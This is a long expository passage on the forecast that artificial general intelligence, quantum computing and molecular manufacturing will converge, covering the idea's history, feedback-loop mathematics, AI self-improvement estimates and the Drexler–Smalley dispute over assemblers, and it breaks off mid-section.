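# The Convergence of Artificial General Intelligence, Quantum Computing and Molecular Nanotechnology

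## The three technologies and the history of expecting them together

The convergence of artificial general intelligence, quantum computing and molecular nanotechnology is a forecast about three technologies, none of which yet exists in mature form. They are AI that can do any intellectual work, computers that exploit quantum mechanics, and factories that build products molecule by molecule. Supporters of the forecast expect the three to strengthen one another, and so to change society far more together than any one would alone. Similar ideas go back to a 1959 physics lecture and appear in several decades of popular books and government studies. These works rarely listed exactly the same technologies, and they often used the same word, especially "nanotechnology", for quite different things.

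### Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can, including scientific research. It is called "general" to distinguish it from systems that handle one task, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best human experts in almost every field.

Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, gave an early, practical definition of AGI as systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind, from running a mine to planning a battle. Such systems need not be conscious or work like a brain. Mark Gubrud was a researcher at the University of Maryland, and few AI researchers noticed the phrase at the time. The term later became popular independently of his paper. In *Who coined the term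 “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested it as the title for a book published in 2005, and that Goertzel heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

Mature AGI would have to take a project of weeks or months from a vague goal to a working result, notice its own mistakes along the way, and cost little enough to run in large numbers. The numbers matter because, as Gubrud pointed out, people could copy such a machine without the twenty years it takes to educate a person. As of December 2026, AI systems run long software projects and prove major theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. They still fall short of the definition because they are less dependable on open-ended work, where no computer can check the answer.

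### Quantum computing

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, physical systems that can be in a combination of 0 and 1. A qubit can be a single atom or a small superconducting circuit, for example. Two numbers called amplitudes describe a qubit, one for 0 and one for 1, and the squares of their sizes give the chances of reading each value. A set of *n* qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each possible string of *n* bits, so 300 qubits have more amplitudes than there are atoms in the observable universe.

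Reading a quantum computer's qubits gives a single string of *n* bits and destroys everything else. Popular accounts often overlook this limit when they conclude that a quantum computer tries every answer at once. A useful quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers build up before the qubits are read. Researchers know how to do this for some problems but not for most. Where it works, the reduction in steps compared with the best classical method is called the quantum speedup.

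Qubits are also fragile, and stray heat or radiation easily spoils a calculation. Engineers therefore encode one reliable logical qubit in several error-prone physical ones. A mature quantum computer is fault-tolerant, meaning it corrects errors quickly enough to run long calculations. The uses that forecasters mention most, breaking today's public-key encryption and simulating complicated molecules, need roughly a thousand or more logical qubits and billions of operations. As of December 2026, the best machines have tens of logical qubits. Quantum sensors and quantum communication links use the same physics but are not computers, although many forecasts group all three as "quantum technology".

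### Molecular manufacturing

Molecular manufacturing means making products by guiding molecules into place with atomic precision under program control. Its basic operation is mechanosynthesis, in which a tool brings a reactive molecule to a chosen spot on a workpiece to form or break a particular chemical bond. Chemists and living cells already make atomically precise molecules, but they depend largely on molecules drifting together in a liquid. A molecular manufacturing system would instead put each piece where the design calls for it, eventually building a large solid object. Advocates propose doing this with a nanofactory, where vast numbers of molecular tools would work in parallel, perhaps also making parts for more nanofactories.

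Very little of what companies sell as nanotechnology has anything to do with molecular manufacturing. The usual American definition covers any product or process that depends on something between 1 and 100 nanometres in size. (A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a human hair is about 80,000 nanometres thick.) *A Map of the Nanoworld*, by Munshi, Kurian and colleagues, divides the field more usefully into three kinds. "Incremental" nanotechnology improves familiar goods with finer ingredients, such as ultrafine clays in cosmetics or carbon nanofibres in plastics. "Evolutionary" nanotechnology covers things whose behaviour is not explained by size reduction alone, such as carbon nanotubes. "Radical" nanotechnology, which includes molecular manufacturing, is the original and still unfulfilled promise of building to order at the smallest scale.

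Micrometre-scale machines are also distinct from molecular nanotechnology. Manufacturers etch the moving parts of a phone's motion sensor out of silicon, and these parts are a few micrometres, or a few thousand nanometres, across. A silicon cube one micrometre on a side holds about 50 billion atoms, and nobody chooses where individual atoms go. A tiny robot is therefore evidence of progress in molecular manufacturing only if someone built it by placing molecules.

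Molecular nanotechnology is by far the least developed of the three technologies. In its mature form, a nanofactory would turn cheap raw chemicals into products weighing kilograms within hours or days, with very few atoms out of place. As of December 2026, researchers are still placing single groups of atoms on a surface. In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, Umbrello and Baum (2018) call the technology "atomically precise manufacturing" and start from the position that it does not exist and may not be feasible.

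### From Feynman to Kurzweil, 1959–2005

Most histories start with a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave at the California Institute of Technology on December 29, 1959. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, Feynman (1960) said that the principles of physics do not rule out "maneuvering things atom by atom". The only reason people had not done it, he said, was that "we are too big".

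Feynman suggested a way to build very small machines in stages. An operator's levers would drive a set of mechanical hands at one-quarter scale. Those hands would make tools and further hands at a quarter of their own size, and so on, with better precision at every stage. If each set made ten smaller sets, the operator would end up with an enormous number of tiny workshops. They would need little material because volume falls with the cube of length. A billion lathes at 1/4,000 scale contain less than 2 percent of the material in one full-sized lathe. The scheme includes the idea of machine tools multiplying using little material, but it is not yet self-replication, because each generation makes smaller machines rather than copies of itself.

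Feynman also observed in the talk that no computer of the day could recognise a face. He attributed this to how few elements the machines had, and expected computers with millions of times as many to be able to "make judgments". Their parts would have to be tiny, because the speed of light would limit how fast a machine the size of the Pentagon could calculate. Feynman added that circuits of a few atoms would obey quantum mechanics, so engineers might build with quantized energy levels or spins. This remark concerned new kinds of component, not quantum computing. The idea of a computer that gains its speed from quantum mechanics came about two decades later, and Feynman was also among its originators.

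The engineer Eric Drexler turned the vision of atomic control into a programme, first in a 1981 technical paper and then for the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The book describes "assemblers", tiny machines that would build objects atom by atom, clear blocked capillaries and remove pollutants from the air. It also introduced "grey goo", a scenario in which such machines copy themselves without limit. Terence Monmaney, who reviewed the book for the *New York Times*, compared Drexler's confidence with the old promise of nuclear power too cheap to meter. In a passage that Munshi and colleagues quote, Drexler later argued that the easiest and most efficient systems would lack the abilities that runaway copying requires, and by 2007 had come to favour desktop-scale factories over free assemblers.

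*Engines of Creation* also linked nanotechnology to AI, but in the opposite direction to Feynman, who had expected small parts to make computers clever. According to *Nanotech and AI*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, the book held that automated design systems would make possible nanosystems far too complex for humans to design, whether or not the design systems reached human-level intelligence.

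Gubrud put the two directions together in 1997, in the paper that contains the early definition of AGI. Gubrud's abstract was for a poster at the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology, and its main subject was war, but a short passage in the full paper describes a loop between AI and nanotechnology. Nanosystems would be the most complicated electromechanical systems ever devised, so human-equivalent AI could greatly speed their development. Assemblers could in turn manufacture machines with enormous numbers of active devices, which could push machine intelligence well beyond the human level. Gubrud did not estimate how strong either effect would be, and the loop did not involve quantum computers.

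They did not really come into Michio Kaku's *Visions* either, a popular forecast that Kirkus Reviews dated to October of the same year, although the book did have "quantum" in its list. Publishers Weekly summarised its thesis as a coming convergence of quantum physics, computer science and biotechnology. Kaku, a theoretical physicist, meant quantum physics in general, and the book's contents place quantum transistors in the part about computers. The book gave molecular manufacturing little attention. In *Physicist Michio Kaku dismissive of nanotech*, a reader's post on a Foresight Institute website, David Coutts quoted Kaku's verdict that nanotechnology remained "purely speculative at this point". The two forecasts from that year each covered part of the trio and omitted what the other included.

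The idea reached a much larger public in April 2000, when *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as technologies whose products might copy themselves, and asked whether people should give up some lines of research. The essay drew far more attention than earlier warnings because it came from a leading computer engineer. It also contained a convergence argument. Joy had expected progress in computing to slow down, but abandoned that view after learning about molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit components. Joy thought such circuits might make computers a million times as powerful by 2030 as the personal computers of 2000, enough for robots of human-level intelligence.

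Meanwhile, governments were adopting the vocabulary and changing its meaning. In 2000 President Clinton announced the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which defined nanotechnology broadly by size, so that it included coatings and computer chips. That September the National Science Foundation held a workshop on how nanotechnology would affect society. Munshi and colleagues report that the participants dismissed the idea that radical nanotechnology would emerge soon. Two years later Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge edited *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, the best-known official statement of the convergence idea. Its four fields were nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, or "nano-bio-info-cogno" for short.

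The report made bold suggestions about human beings and their abilities. One, quoted in Baird and Vogt's *Societal and Ethical Interactions with Nanotechnology ("SEIN")*, was that within a century humanity might become like "a single, distributed and interconnected" brain. Baird and Vogt thought this change would severely strain existing institutions. The report included nanotechnology in the broad sense, but gave neither AGI nor quantum computing its own heading. Greenpeace's *Future Technologies, Today's Choices* (2003) surveyed nanotechnology, AI and robotics together, a selection closer to Joy's.

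Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, took up Joy's three fields in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and drew the opposite conclusion. He described three overlapping revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, using "robotics" mainly to mean AI beyond the human level, and dated the resulting transformation, the "singularity", to 2045. This is probably the closest a famous forecast has come to this report's three technologies, since Kurzweil meant nanotechnology in Drexler's sense, but the book treats quantum computing only as one possible kind of hardware. Much of Kurzweil's confidence came from extrapolated growth curves. Discussing his earlier claims that many measures of technology grow at a double-exponential rate, Baird and Vogt asked people to examine the facts as well as the perception of speed.

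### How quantum computing joined the lists

No single author seems to have added quantum computing to the pairing of AI and nanotechnology. The three had appeared together by December 2015 at the latest, when Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, published an essay on a "fourth industrial revolution". It listed them among ten fields of breakthrough, along with others such as 3D printing and energy storage. Schwab argued that many technologies were advancing at the same time, but he did not argue that these three had a special relation to one another.

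In a US Army War College study, *Estimation of Technology Convergence by 2035*, Delcour, Duncan and colleagues (2020) tried to determine how, when and where eight fields were likely to converge in ways that matter to the army. The fields included AI, quantum technology and nanotechnology. The team consisted of four military officers and a State Department official, who did the work in 24 weeks as part of a master's degree. They described themselves as analysts without expertise in the subject matter, and the study does not represent official policy.

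Delcour and colleagues began with 31 innovations that they judged likely and said that unrestricted convergence among them could produce about 1.7 × 10⁴⁶ outcomes. That figure equals 31³¹, which counts every way of filling 31 places with any of the 31 innovations, including repeats and different orders. The number of distinct groups that can be formed from them is 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion. Either number was too large to examine case by case, so the team narrowed the possibilities to six through group discussion, trend analysis, network analysis and, as it acknowledged, intuition. The six were a quantum internet joined to optical networks, human-machine interfaces, smart cities, robots in hostile places, small stealthy robots, and field equipment that mines and manufactures its own materials. The team nevertheless rated its confidence in these convergences as "high".

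None of the six depends on AGI, a fault-tolerant quantum computer or molecular manufacturing. "Quantum" here mostly means secure communication and sensing, and "nanotechnology" means things like graphene power sources in contact lenses and soft materials for robots. In the network analysis, robotics, AI and autonomous systems stood to gain most from innovations across the eight fields, whereas nanotechnology enabled advances elsewhere and gained little in return. Gubrud's loop requires nanotechnology to benefit from the other technologies as well as help them. But the result reflects the 31 innovations the team chose, which involve ordinary nanotechnology, so it is weak evidence about molecular manufacturing.

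More recent lists usually keep AI and quantum technology but drop nanotechnology. In OODA Loop's *The Tech Trinity*, Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, groups AI and quantum technology with biotechnology. He asserts that quantum machines will soon accelerate AI but doesn't estimate by how much. The World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence Report* (2025) covers eight domains, including AI, quantum technologies, engineering biology and advanced materials, but not molecular manufacturing. The Blog of the APA's *Homo HURAQUS 2050 and the Disruptive Techno-Convergence Era* (2026) combines AI and quantum technology with humanoid robots and synthetic biology. Helbing, who is interested in how such technologies might help govern societies, does include nanotechnology in the review *Emerging Cybernetic Societies in the Age of Nano-, Neuro- and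 Quantum Technologies* (2025). Biotechnology probably replaced nanotechnology on most lists because it already builds useful things out of molecules, while nanofactories exist only as designs.

Few serious authors treat AGI, quantum computing and molecular manufacturing, and only those three, as one subject. Much more of the relevant work covers one or two of them. Gubrud dealt with AGI and assemblers, and Umbrello and Baum count AI among the areas that atomically precise manufacturing would affect. Computer scientists have written a great deal about quantum computing and AI. The pairing of quantum computing with molecular manufacturing seems to have attracted the least attention, presumably mostly from chemists who hope to simulate molecules. Anyone who wants to judge the three-way forecast has to piece the case together from work that nearly always addressed a narrower question.

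## What convergence means and how the argument for it runs

"Convergence" covers at least four claims about a group of technologies. They may arrive in the same years, share tools and knowledge, be worth more together than apart, or speed up one another's progress. Only the last two give a reason to expect more from the group than the sum of what each would do alone.

### Four claims under one word

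In 1876 Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone and Nikolaus Otto built the four-stroke engine, the ancestor of most car engines. Both inventions changed daily life, but neither depended on the other. A forecaster could have studied their effects separately and added up the results. Technologies that arrive together may strain institutions, since people have to adapt to several things at once, but arriving together doesn't make any of them more useful.

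Technologies are more closely connected when they share tools and knowledge. The economist Nathan Rosenberg described a classic case in 1963, in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*. Makers of guns, sewing machines and bicycles sold very different goods, but all had to cut metal parts accurately, so they relied on similar lathes and milling machines. Rosenberg called this "technological convergence". Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT*, applies the idea to computing and emphasises the knowledge that builds up in the industry supplying the tools. A better milling machine made both bicycles and sewing machines cheaper, although owning a bicycle did not make a sewing machine more useful.

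Official programmes have often meant something like this second claim. In *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, Roco and Bainbridge (2002) hoped to "unify science based on the unity of nature". According to *Systems of Global Governance in the Era of Human-Machine Convergence* (Battaglia, Mei and Dumas, 2018), a National Science Foundation workshop popularised this four-field version in 2001, and a European expert group widened it in 2004 to include the social sciences, policy and philosophy. Bringing fields together may well produce good research, but that does not mean the resulting products will multiply one another's effects.

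Steel frames and passenger lifts together made the skyscraper possible. A steel frame was of limited use in an office building without a lift, because tenants would not climb many flights of stairs. Lifts alone were not enough either, since a tall brick building needed very thick walls at the bottom to carry the floors above. Economists call such technologies complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is present.

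A feedback loop goes further, because an advance in one technology improves another, which then improves the first. In the 1770s the English ironmaster John Wilkinson built a machine that could bore iron cylinders accurately enough for James Watt's steam engine. In 1776 one of Watt's first commercial engines began blowing air into Wilkinson's own blast furnace, so the engine that better ironworking had improved now improved ironworking in turn by helping to make more iron.

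Current writing often conflates the claims. The executive summary of the *Technology Convergence Report* opens with technologies "maturing simultaneously" and goes straight to value "that no single innovation could deliver", although the first claim does not support the second. The World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence Is Redefining Competitive Advantage* (2026) at least uses separate words for combination, convergence and compounding. At a World Economic Forum panel in Dubai in October 2024, after the speakers had named several advanced technologies, the moderator, the technology investor Azeem Azhar, rightly asked how this was more than "a shopping list".

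### A test for complements

Let V stand for the value that people get from whatever technologies they have. Technologies A and B are complements if

V(A,B) − V(B) > V(A) − V(neither).

The left side of the inequality is what A adds when B is already there, and the right side is what A adds by itself. Suppose a building plot supports five lettable floors with neither a steel frame nor a lift, six with only a frame, ten with only a lift and twenty with both. The frame adds one floor by itself but ten when there is a lift, and the lift adds five by itself but fourteen when there is a frame. The extra gain from having both is nine floors in each case. The two gains always match because rearranging the inequality gives the same test with A and B swapped.

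The panel in Dubai offered a more recent example. During the COVID-19 pandemic the vaccine maker BioNTech acquired InstaDeep, an AI company whose software could give early warning of new variants. Azhar said this let BioNTech prepare vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization had formally identified the variants. Early warning and the ability to make vaccines are each more valuable to a company that has both.

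If the inequality points the other way, A and B are substitutes, and each reduces the need for the other. AI and quantum computing could be substitutes in chemistry. The more accurately an AI system can predict a molecule's behaviour on an ordinary computer, the less a quantum computer would add. The same pair might be complements in another use, so calling two technologies complementary makes little sense without naming the use.

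The test also concerns value at a given moment, not the speed of progress. Lifts, for example, made steel frames more valuable without making anyone better at producing steel. Passing the test therefore doesn't justify a forecast of accelerating change, which also needs a feedback loop.

### How strong a feedback loop has to be

The loop gain, g, is the share of an initial improvement that returns after one trip round the loop. Suppose AI designs a better way to make chips, the new process yields faster chips, and the faster chips improve AI. If the first improvement is worth 10 points and g is 0.5, the loop returns 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25 and so on, and the total approaches 20. As long as g is below 1, the total is the first improvement multiplied by

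1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g).

A gain of 0.5 therefore doubles the first improvement, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. When g is 1, each trip returns as much as the one before, and when g is above 1, each returns more until some resource runs out.

Small differences in g matter most when g is near 1. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the multiplier only from 2 to about 2.2, but raising g from 0.9 to 0.95 increases it from 10 to 20. Nobody can estimate g to within 0.05 for a loop among technologies that do not yet exist, so two forecasters might agree on nearly everything and still expect very different futures.

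Weak links matter too, because the gain of a loop is the product of the gains of its links. Three links that each pass on 80 percent of an improvement give a gain of about 0.51. If one of them passes on only 10 percent, the gain drops to 0.064, even though the other two still pass on 80 percent.

The best available estimates are for a loop that contains only AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) multiply the strengths of the links in each loop and add up the results. They find that progress accelerates without outside help if this total, the loop gain, exceeds 1. On their figures, this requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI benchmarks, to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since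 coding agents appeared, which corresponds to a loop gain of about 0.6 and a multiplier of about 2.5. They also think the productivity gain per point has been rising lately, so the loop may yet pass the threshold.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, had gone further, concluding that the loop is probably strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Much of the disagreement arises because the paper describes a later stage, when AI has taken over AI research entirely. At that stage, making software more efficient is like hiring more researchers. The gain depends on whether software efficiency grows faster than the research effort needed to keep improving it. Forethought thinks it probably does. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have been tripling each year, which would put a fully automated loop almost exactly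 at the threshold for overcoming diminishing returns.

Molecular manufacturing and quantum computing enter the argument when several feedback loops connect. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a "recursive reproduction number", which is the strength of feedback relative to the rate at which further progress gets harder. As in an epidemic, a value of 1 separates growth from dying out. Burtsev shows that a group of research organisations can be above 1 together even when every member is below 1 alone.

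The same mathematics works for technologies. Suppose each unit of improvement in AI or molecular manufacturing leads to 0.6 units of further improvement in the same technology and 0.5 units in the other. If both improve by one unit, each then gains another 1.1 units, and the pair keeps growing although neither could do so alone. If the effect on the other technology is only 0.1 units, each gains 0.7 and growth fades. If AI helps molecular manufacturing but gets nothing in return, the combined gain stays at 0.6, no matter how much AI helps. A precise convergence forecast therefore has to include the claim that the links between technologies are strong and run in both directions.

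*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy, where research in one sector helps other sectors and higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5 percent of work in other sectors leads within six years to a mathematical singularity, a point at which the model's growth becomes infinite. Almost nobody expects literally infinite growth.

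How quickly a strong loop acts also depends on how long each trip around it takes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the generation time and shows that a singularity is impossible unless it shrinks rapidly towards zero. For less extreme cases, Burtsev's model limits an improvement's growth rate to ln(R)/τ, where R is the reproduction number and τ is the generation time. Adding research effort cannot raise the rate above this limit. If R is 1.5 and each trip takes two years, the improvement needs at least 3.4 years to double. With trips of three months, it could double in about five months. This matters for convergence because a loop that passes through a laboratory or a factory will probably be much slower than one that involves only software.

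Self-feeding growth can also be brief. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case with two necessary processes, only one of which AI improves. If each accounts for half the total cost and AI makes one free, the total falls only by half, and the other process becomes the bottleneck. In Burtsev's model, the gain can fall back below 1 as the remaining improvements get harder to find.

Steep growth curves, which popular forecasts have relied on heavily, provide little evidence about the loop. A large enough research budget can produce fast progress even when the loop is weak, and Burtsev notes that a loop that has only just passed the threshold can look like ordinary growth. Detecting such a loop requires measuring its links directly.

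### The argument in four premises

Few supporters of the convergence forecast spell out every step. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AGI can do physical science and engineering at great scale.
2. Molecular manufacturing and large quantum computers are physically possible, and lack of research effort is the main thing holding them back.
3. Each of the three technologies makes the others more powerful or faster to develop.
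4. Society puts the results to use quickly.

The conclusion is that the three technologies will bring change larger and faster than the industrial revolution, when output per person in Britain took roughly a century to double.

Much of the case for premise 1 is that people can copy software. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, cites an estimate that improving computer chips at the historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people is slow and expensive. The report puts the growth of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, at about tenfold a year. A little over a year of such growth would be enough to run 18 times as many artificial researchers.

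Adding more researchers does not make a chemical reaction run faster, however. Genewein and colleagues accept that artificial researchers would still have to wait for experiments, and that this could hold them to the pace of laboratory science. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, point to AlphaFold 2, an AI system that made a breakthrough in predicting the shapes of proteins, a problem with too many possibilities for human scientists to solve. But AlphaFold 2 learned from a huge collection of protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and no comparable collection exists for the reactions a nanofactory would use.

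If highly capable AI systems with well-equipped laboratories produced ten times as many hypotheses but hardly any more confirmed results, that would be strong evidence against premise 1. Something similar could happen if AI improved mainly at tasks whose answers a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and in their model AI research accelerates while the wider economy does not.

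Premise 2 combines a claim about physics with a claim about effort. The claim about quantum computers would be wrong if errors grew with machine size faster than error correction could remove them. The claim about molecular manufacturing would be weakened if tools could not place atoms reliably or quickly enough to build anything large. Clarke and Whittlestone call the feasibility of molecular manufacturing "unclear", and Genewein and colleagues warn that even superintelligence might be unable to rearrange matter at will.

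The claim about effort is harder to refute, because supporters can always blame slow progress on a lack of money. Azhar described a nanotechnology company whose research began in the mid-1990s and said such work needs 20 years of funding, whereas most venture capital funds last little more than ten. This could mean that investors are too impatient or that the work is inherently slow. If well-funded programmes with excellent AI designers kept stalling on experiments that nobody could shorten, research effort would not be the main obstacle.

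The "or" in premise 3 is important because it covers two different relationships. Technologies that make one another more powerful are complements, while technologies that speed up one another's development may form a feedback loop. The forecast does not need all six possible one-way links among the three technologies, but it does need each technology to contribute something substantial. If AI on ordinary computers could simulate molecules well enough for almost every purpose, quantum computing could drop out of the loop, leaving a convergence of two technologies.

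Premise 4 is about people and institutions. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, Rosenberg argues that nobody can be sure how fast or how far a new technology will spread. Genewein and colleagues mention that AGI may be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than the internet's and slow enough for societies to adapt. They also list a deliberate slowdown as a possibility, perhaps after an accident or a public backlash. The premise would be false if companies and governments left cheap, reliable systems largely unused for decades.

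Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow without some numbers. Premise 3 would still be true if every link passed on only 5 percent of an improvement, but the loops would then add almost nothing. But AGI might transform society on its own, in which case premises 1 and 4 could support the conclusion without the other two.

### Why multiplying the odds can mislead

One way to judge a four-part argument is to give each part a probability and multiply them. Suppose a forecaster gives 60 percent to AGI that can do physical science at scale, 50 percent to people building both quantum computers and molecular nanotechnology, 50 percent to strong links among the three technologies, and 60 percent to rapid adoption. The product is 9 percent, so the forecast looks unlikely.

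Multiplying the overall probabilities of the parts is correct only if the parts are independent, and these are not. AGI cannot change what physics allows, but it could supply the research effort that the other technologies lack. The forecaster's 50 percent for building them might be a weighted average of 70 percent with AGI and 20 percent without it. The forecaster should instead multiply the probability of each part given that the earlier parts have come true. If those probabilities are 60, 70, 80 and 70 percent, the product is about 24 percent, even though the overall probability of each part has not changed.

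Dependence among the parts can also make the forecast less likely. If powerful AI frightened governments into restricting it, rapid adoption would be less likely with AGI than without it. Even when dependence helps, all four parts together cannot be more likely than the least likely one.

When any one of several routes would be enough, treating them as independent can give the wrong overall probability. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. If the three were independent, the chance that at least one would suffice would be 96.5 percent. But a common obstacle, such as essential work that AI could not take over, might weaken all three. If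 the first two loops would work only in cases where the third did too, the chance would be only 80 percent. The true chance could also be higher than any calculation from the separate estimates suggests, because loops that are too weak alone may be strong enough together.

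## Molecular manufacturing: how it would work and how far it has come

Premise 2 of the convergence argument is that molecular manufacturing is physically possible and is held back mainly by a lack of research effort. Until recently, the evidence for this was almost all calculations, most of them in a book Drexler published in 1992. Since December 2025 there have also been experiments. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has used mechanosynthesis to attach carbon atoms to silicon two at a time, in patterns of up to 18 atoms. The kind of nanofactory Drexler describes would place about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms an hour.

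### From one bond to a whole product

In a single step of mechanosynthesis, a mechanical arm grips a molecular tool carrying a few reactive atoms, moves it to a chosen spot on the workpiece and presses until a bond forms. The arm then pulls back. If the tool is well designed, its bond to the atoms breaks before the new one does, and the atoms stay on the workpiece. The spent tool goes back down a channel inside the arm for reloading, and a fresh one comes up. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote Drexler's account of this cycle, which would run about a million times a second. It would have to run in a vacuum or a sealed, clean space, because reactive tools would bond with almost any stray molecule.

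According to *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, a single device placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to make one gram. Making a kilogram of diamond-like material in an hour would take about 14 million billion arms working at that speed. Drexler's design for an arm is 100 nanometres long and 30 wide, and has about ten million atoms including its supports, so all 14 million billion arms would together weigh only about 3 grams.

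Small machines can also work quickly. If a robot arm and a copy a million times smaller move their tips at the same speed, the copy finishes each motion in a millionth of the time because its tip travels a millionth of the distance. Drexler made this argument in a 2003 debate that Freitas and Merkle quote.

Most products contain many identical parts, so Drexler gives the routine work to "mills", in which belts and rollers carry tools past a stream of workpieces. The mills would make blocks between a tenth of a micrometre and one micrometre across. Arms would join the blocks into larger parts, and bigger, slower arms would join those, a scheme called convergent assembly. If each part consists of a thousand smaller ones, ten levels are enough to get from molecules to a car, since a car has fewer than 1,000¹⁰ (10³⁰) atoms.

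### The figures in *Nanosystems*

*Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of Drexler's doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, works through an example of a complete factory. The machine would weigh about a kilogram and turn a solution of small organic molecules into a one-kilogram product, about 20 centimetres across, in about an hour. If it could make all its own parts, it could copy itself in about the same time. Drexler estimated its waste heat at roughly one kilowatt. In theory, it would also produce surplus power, because hydrogen from the raw material would combine with oxygen to form water.

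Freitas and Merkle calculated that a different assembler, powered by sound waves, would be far less efficient, using only about 0.001 percent of its energy productively. Each kilogram of product would need at least 3.8 × 10¹² joules, almost a million times the waste heat in Drexler's example, and the electricity would cost about $100,000. They thought later designs could improve on this considerably. The Foresight Institute's *From Feynman to Nanofactories* puts the eventual cost of raw materials and energy at tens of cents per kilogram. Reaching that cost would require an efficient factory design, and nobody has tested one.

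Errors come mainly from heat, which makes the tip of an arm wobble. The typical size of the wobble, σ, is

σ = √(k_B T / s),

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and s is the stiffness of the arm. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre at room temperature, σ is about 0.02 nanometres. Suppose the tool bonds in the wrong place if it strays by 0.16 nanometres, roughly the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. That is eight times σ, which happens about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If the arm were a quarter as stiff, σ would double and the tool would miss about once in 16,000 attempts. This is why Drexler's arms are short and thick.

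Freitas and Merkle report that Drexler's own calculation for a mature arm also gave an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁵ at room temperature. At that rate, a one-kilogram product would still contain about 50 billion misplaced atoms, although a micrometre-sized block of diamond would usually have none. Freitas and Merkle also describe a much simpler "minimal assembler" of about 20 million atoms, which could tolerate an error rate of 10⁻⁸. All these figures for speed, energy and errors are calculated, because nobody has built a molecular arm or mill on which to measure them.

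### The Drexler–Smalley dispute

The best-known attack on the idea came from Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering buckminsterfullerene, a molecule of 60 carbon atoms. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he gave two reasons why he thought assemblers could never work.

Smalley called the first "fat fingers". When a bond forms, the atoms around it also shift, and Smalley thought an assembler would have to control each of them with its own manipulator. The manipulators would also be made of atoms, so they would not all fit in a space about a nanometre wide. Drexler, Freitas, Merkle and J. Storrs Hall replied later that year that many reactions involve only two reactants, so the workpiece can hold one still while a single tool brings the other. The neighbouring atoms do move, but ordinary chemical forces determine where they go.

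The "sticky fingers" objection was that atoms would stick to the manipulator and not release in the right place. Drexler and colleagues conceded that this would happen in some reactions but saw no reason to expect it in all of them. They also pointed to the ribosome, the part of a living cell that joins amino acids into proteins in the order set by genetic instructions. Ribosomes have neither the "fat fingers" nor the "sticky fingers" problem, so neither can be fundamental. This is a good answer to the claim that assemblers are impossible in principle, but it doesn't show that a machine can build diamond, because ribosomes make flexible chains in water.

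Smalley concentrated on that weakness in the last exchange, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. He now accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but he asked where an assembler would get its enzymes and how it would replace damaged ones. He argued that enzymes need water, and that water-based biology cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. He overstated the need for water, since some enzymes work in organic solvents, but those do not build hard crystals either.

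Drexler answered that the mature design contains no enzymes. An enzyme works partly by holding the right molecules together and keeping others out, and a mechanical arm in a vacuum would do both. Early machines that worked in liquid could help build those that work in a vacuum. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together along a few directions would usually give the wrong product.

By then the disagreement was narrower than its angry tone suggested. Both sides accepted that some positioned reactions work, but they disagreed about whether chemists could find enough reliable ones that work without water to build complicated solids. There was little evidence to settle this. In 1999 Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho had used a microscope tip to attach a carbon monoxide molecule to a single iron atom, but the reaction needed a voltage as well as careful positioning.

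### Jones's objections: heat, sticky surfaces and friction

The British physicist Richard Jones, author of *Soft Machines* (2004), raised problems that would remain even if every reaction worked. He questioned copying the rigid gears and bearings of ordinary engineering at a scale where physics favours different designs. He accepted that sophisticated nanomachines are possible, since cells are full of them.

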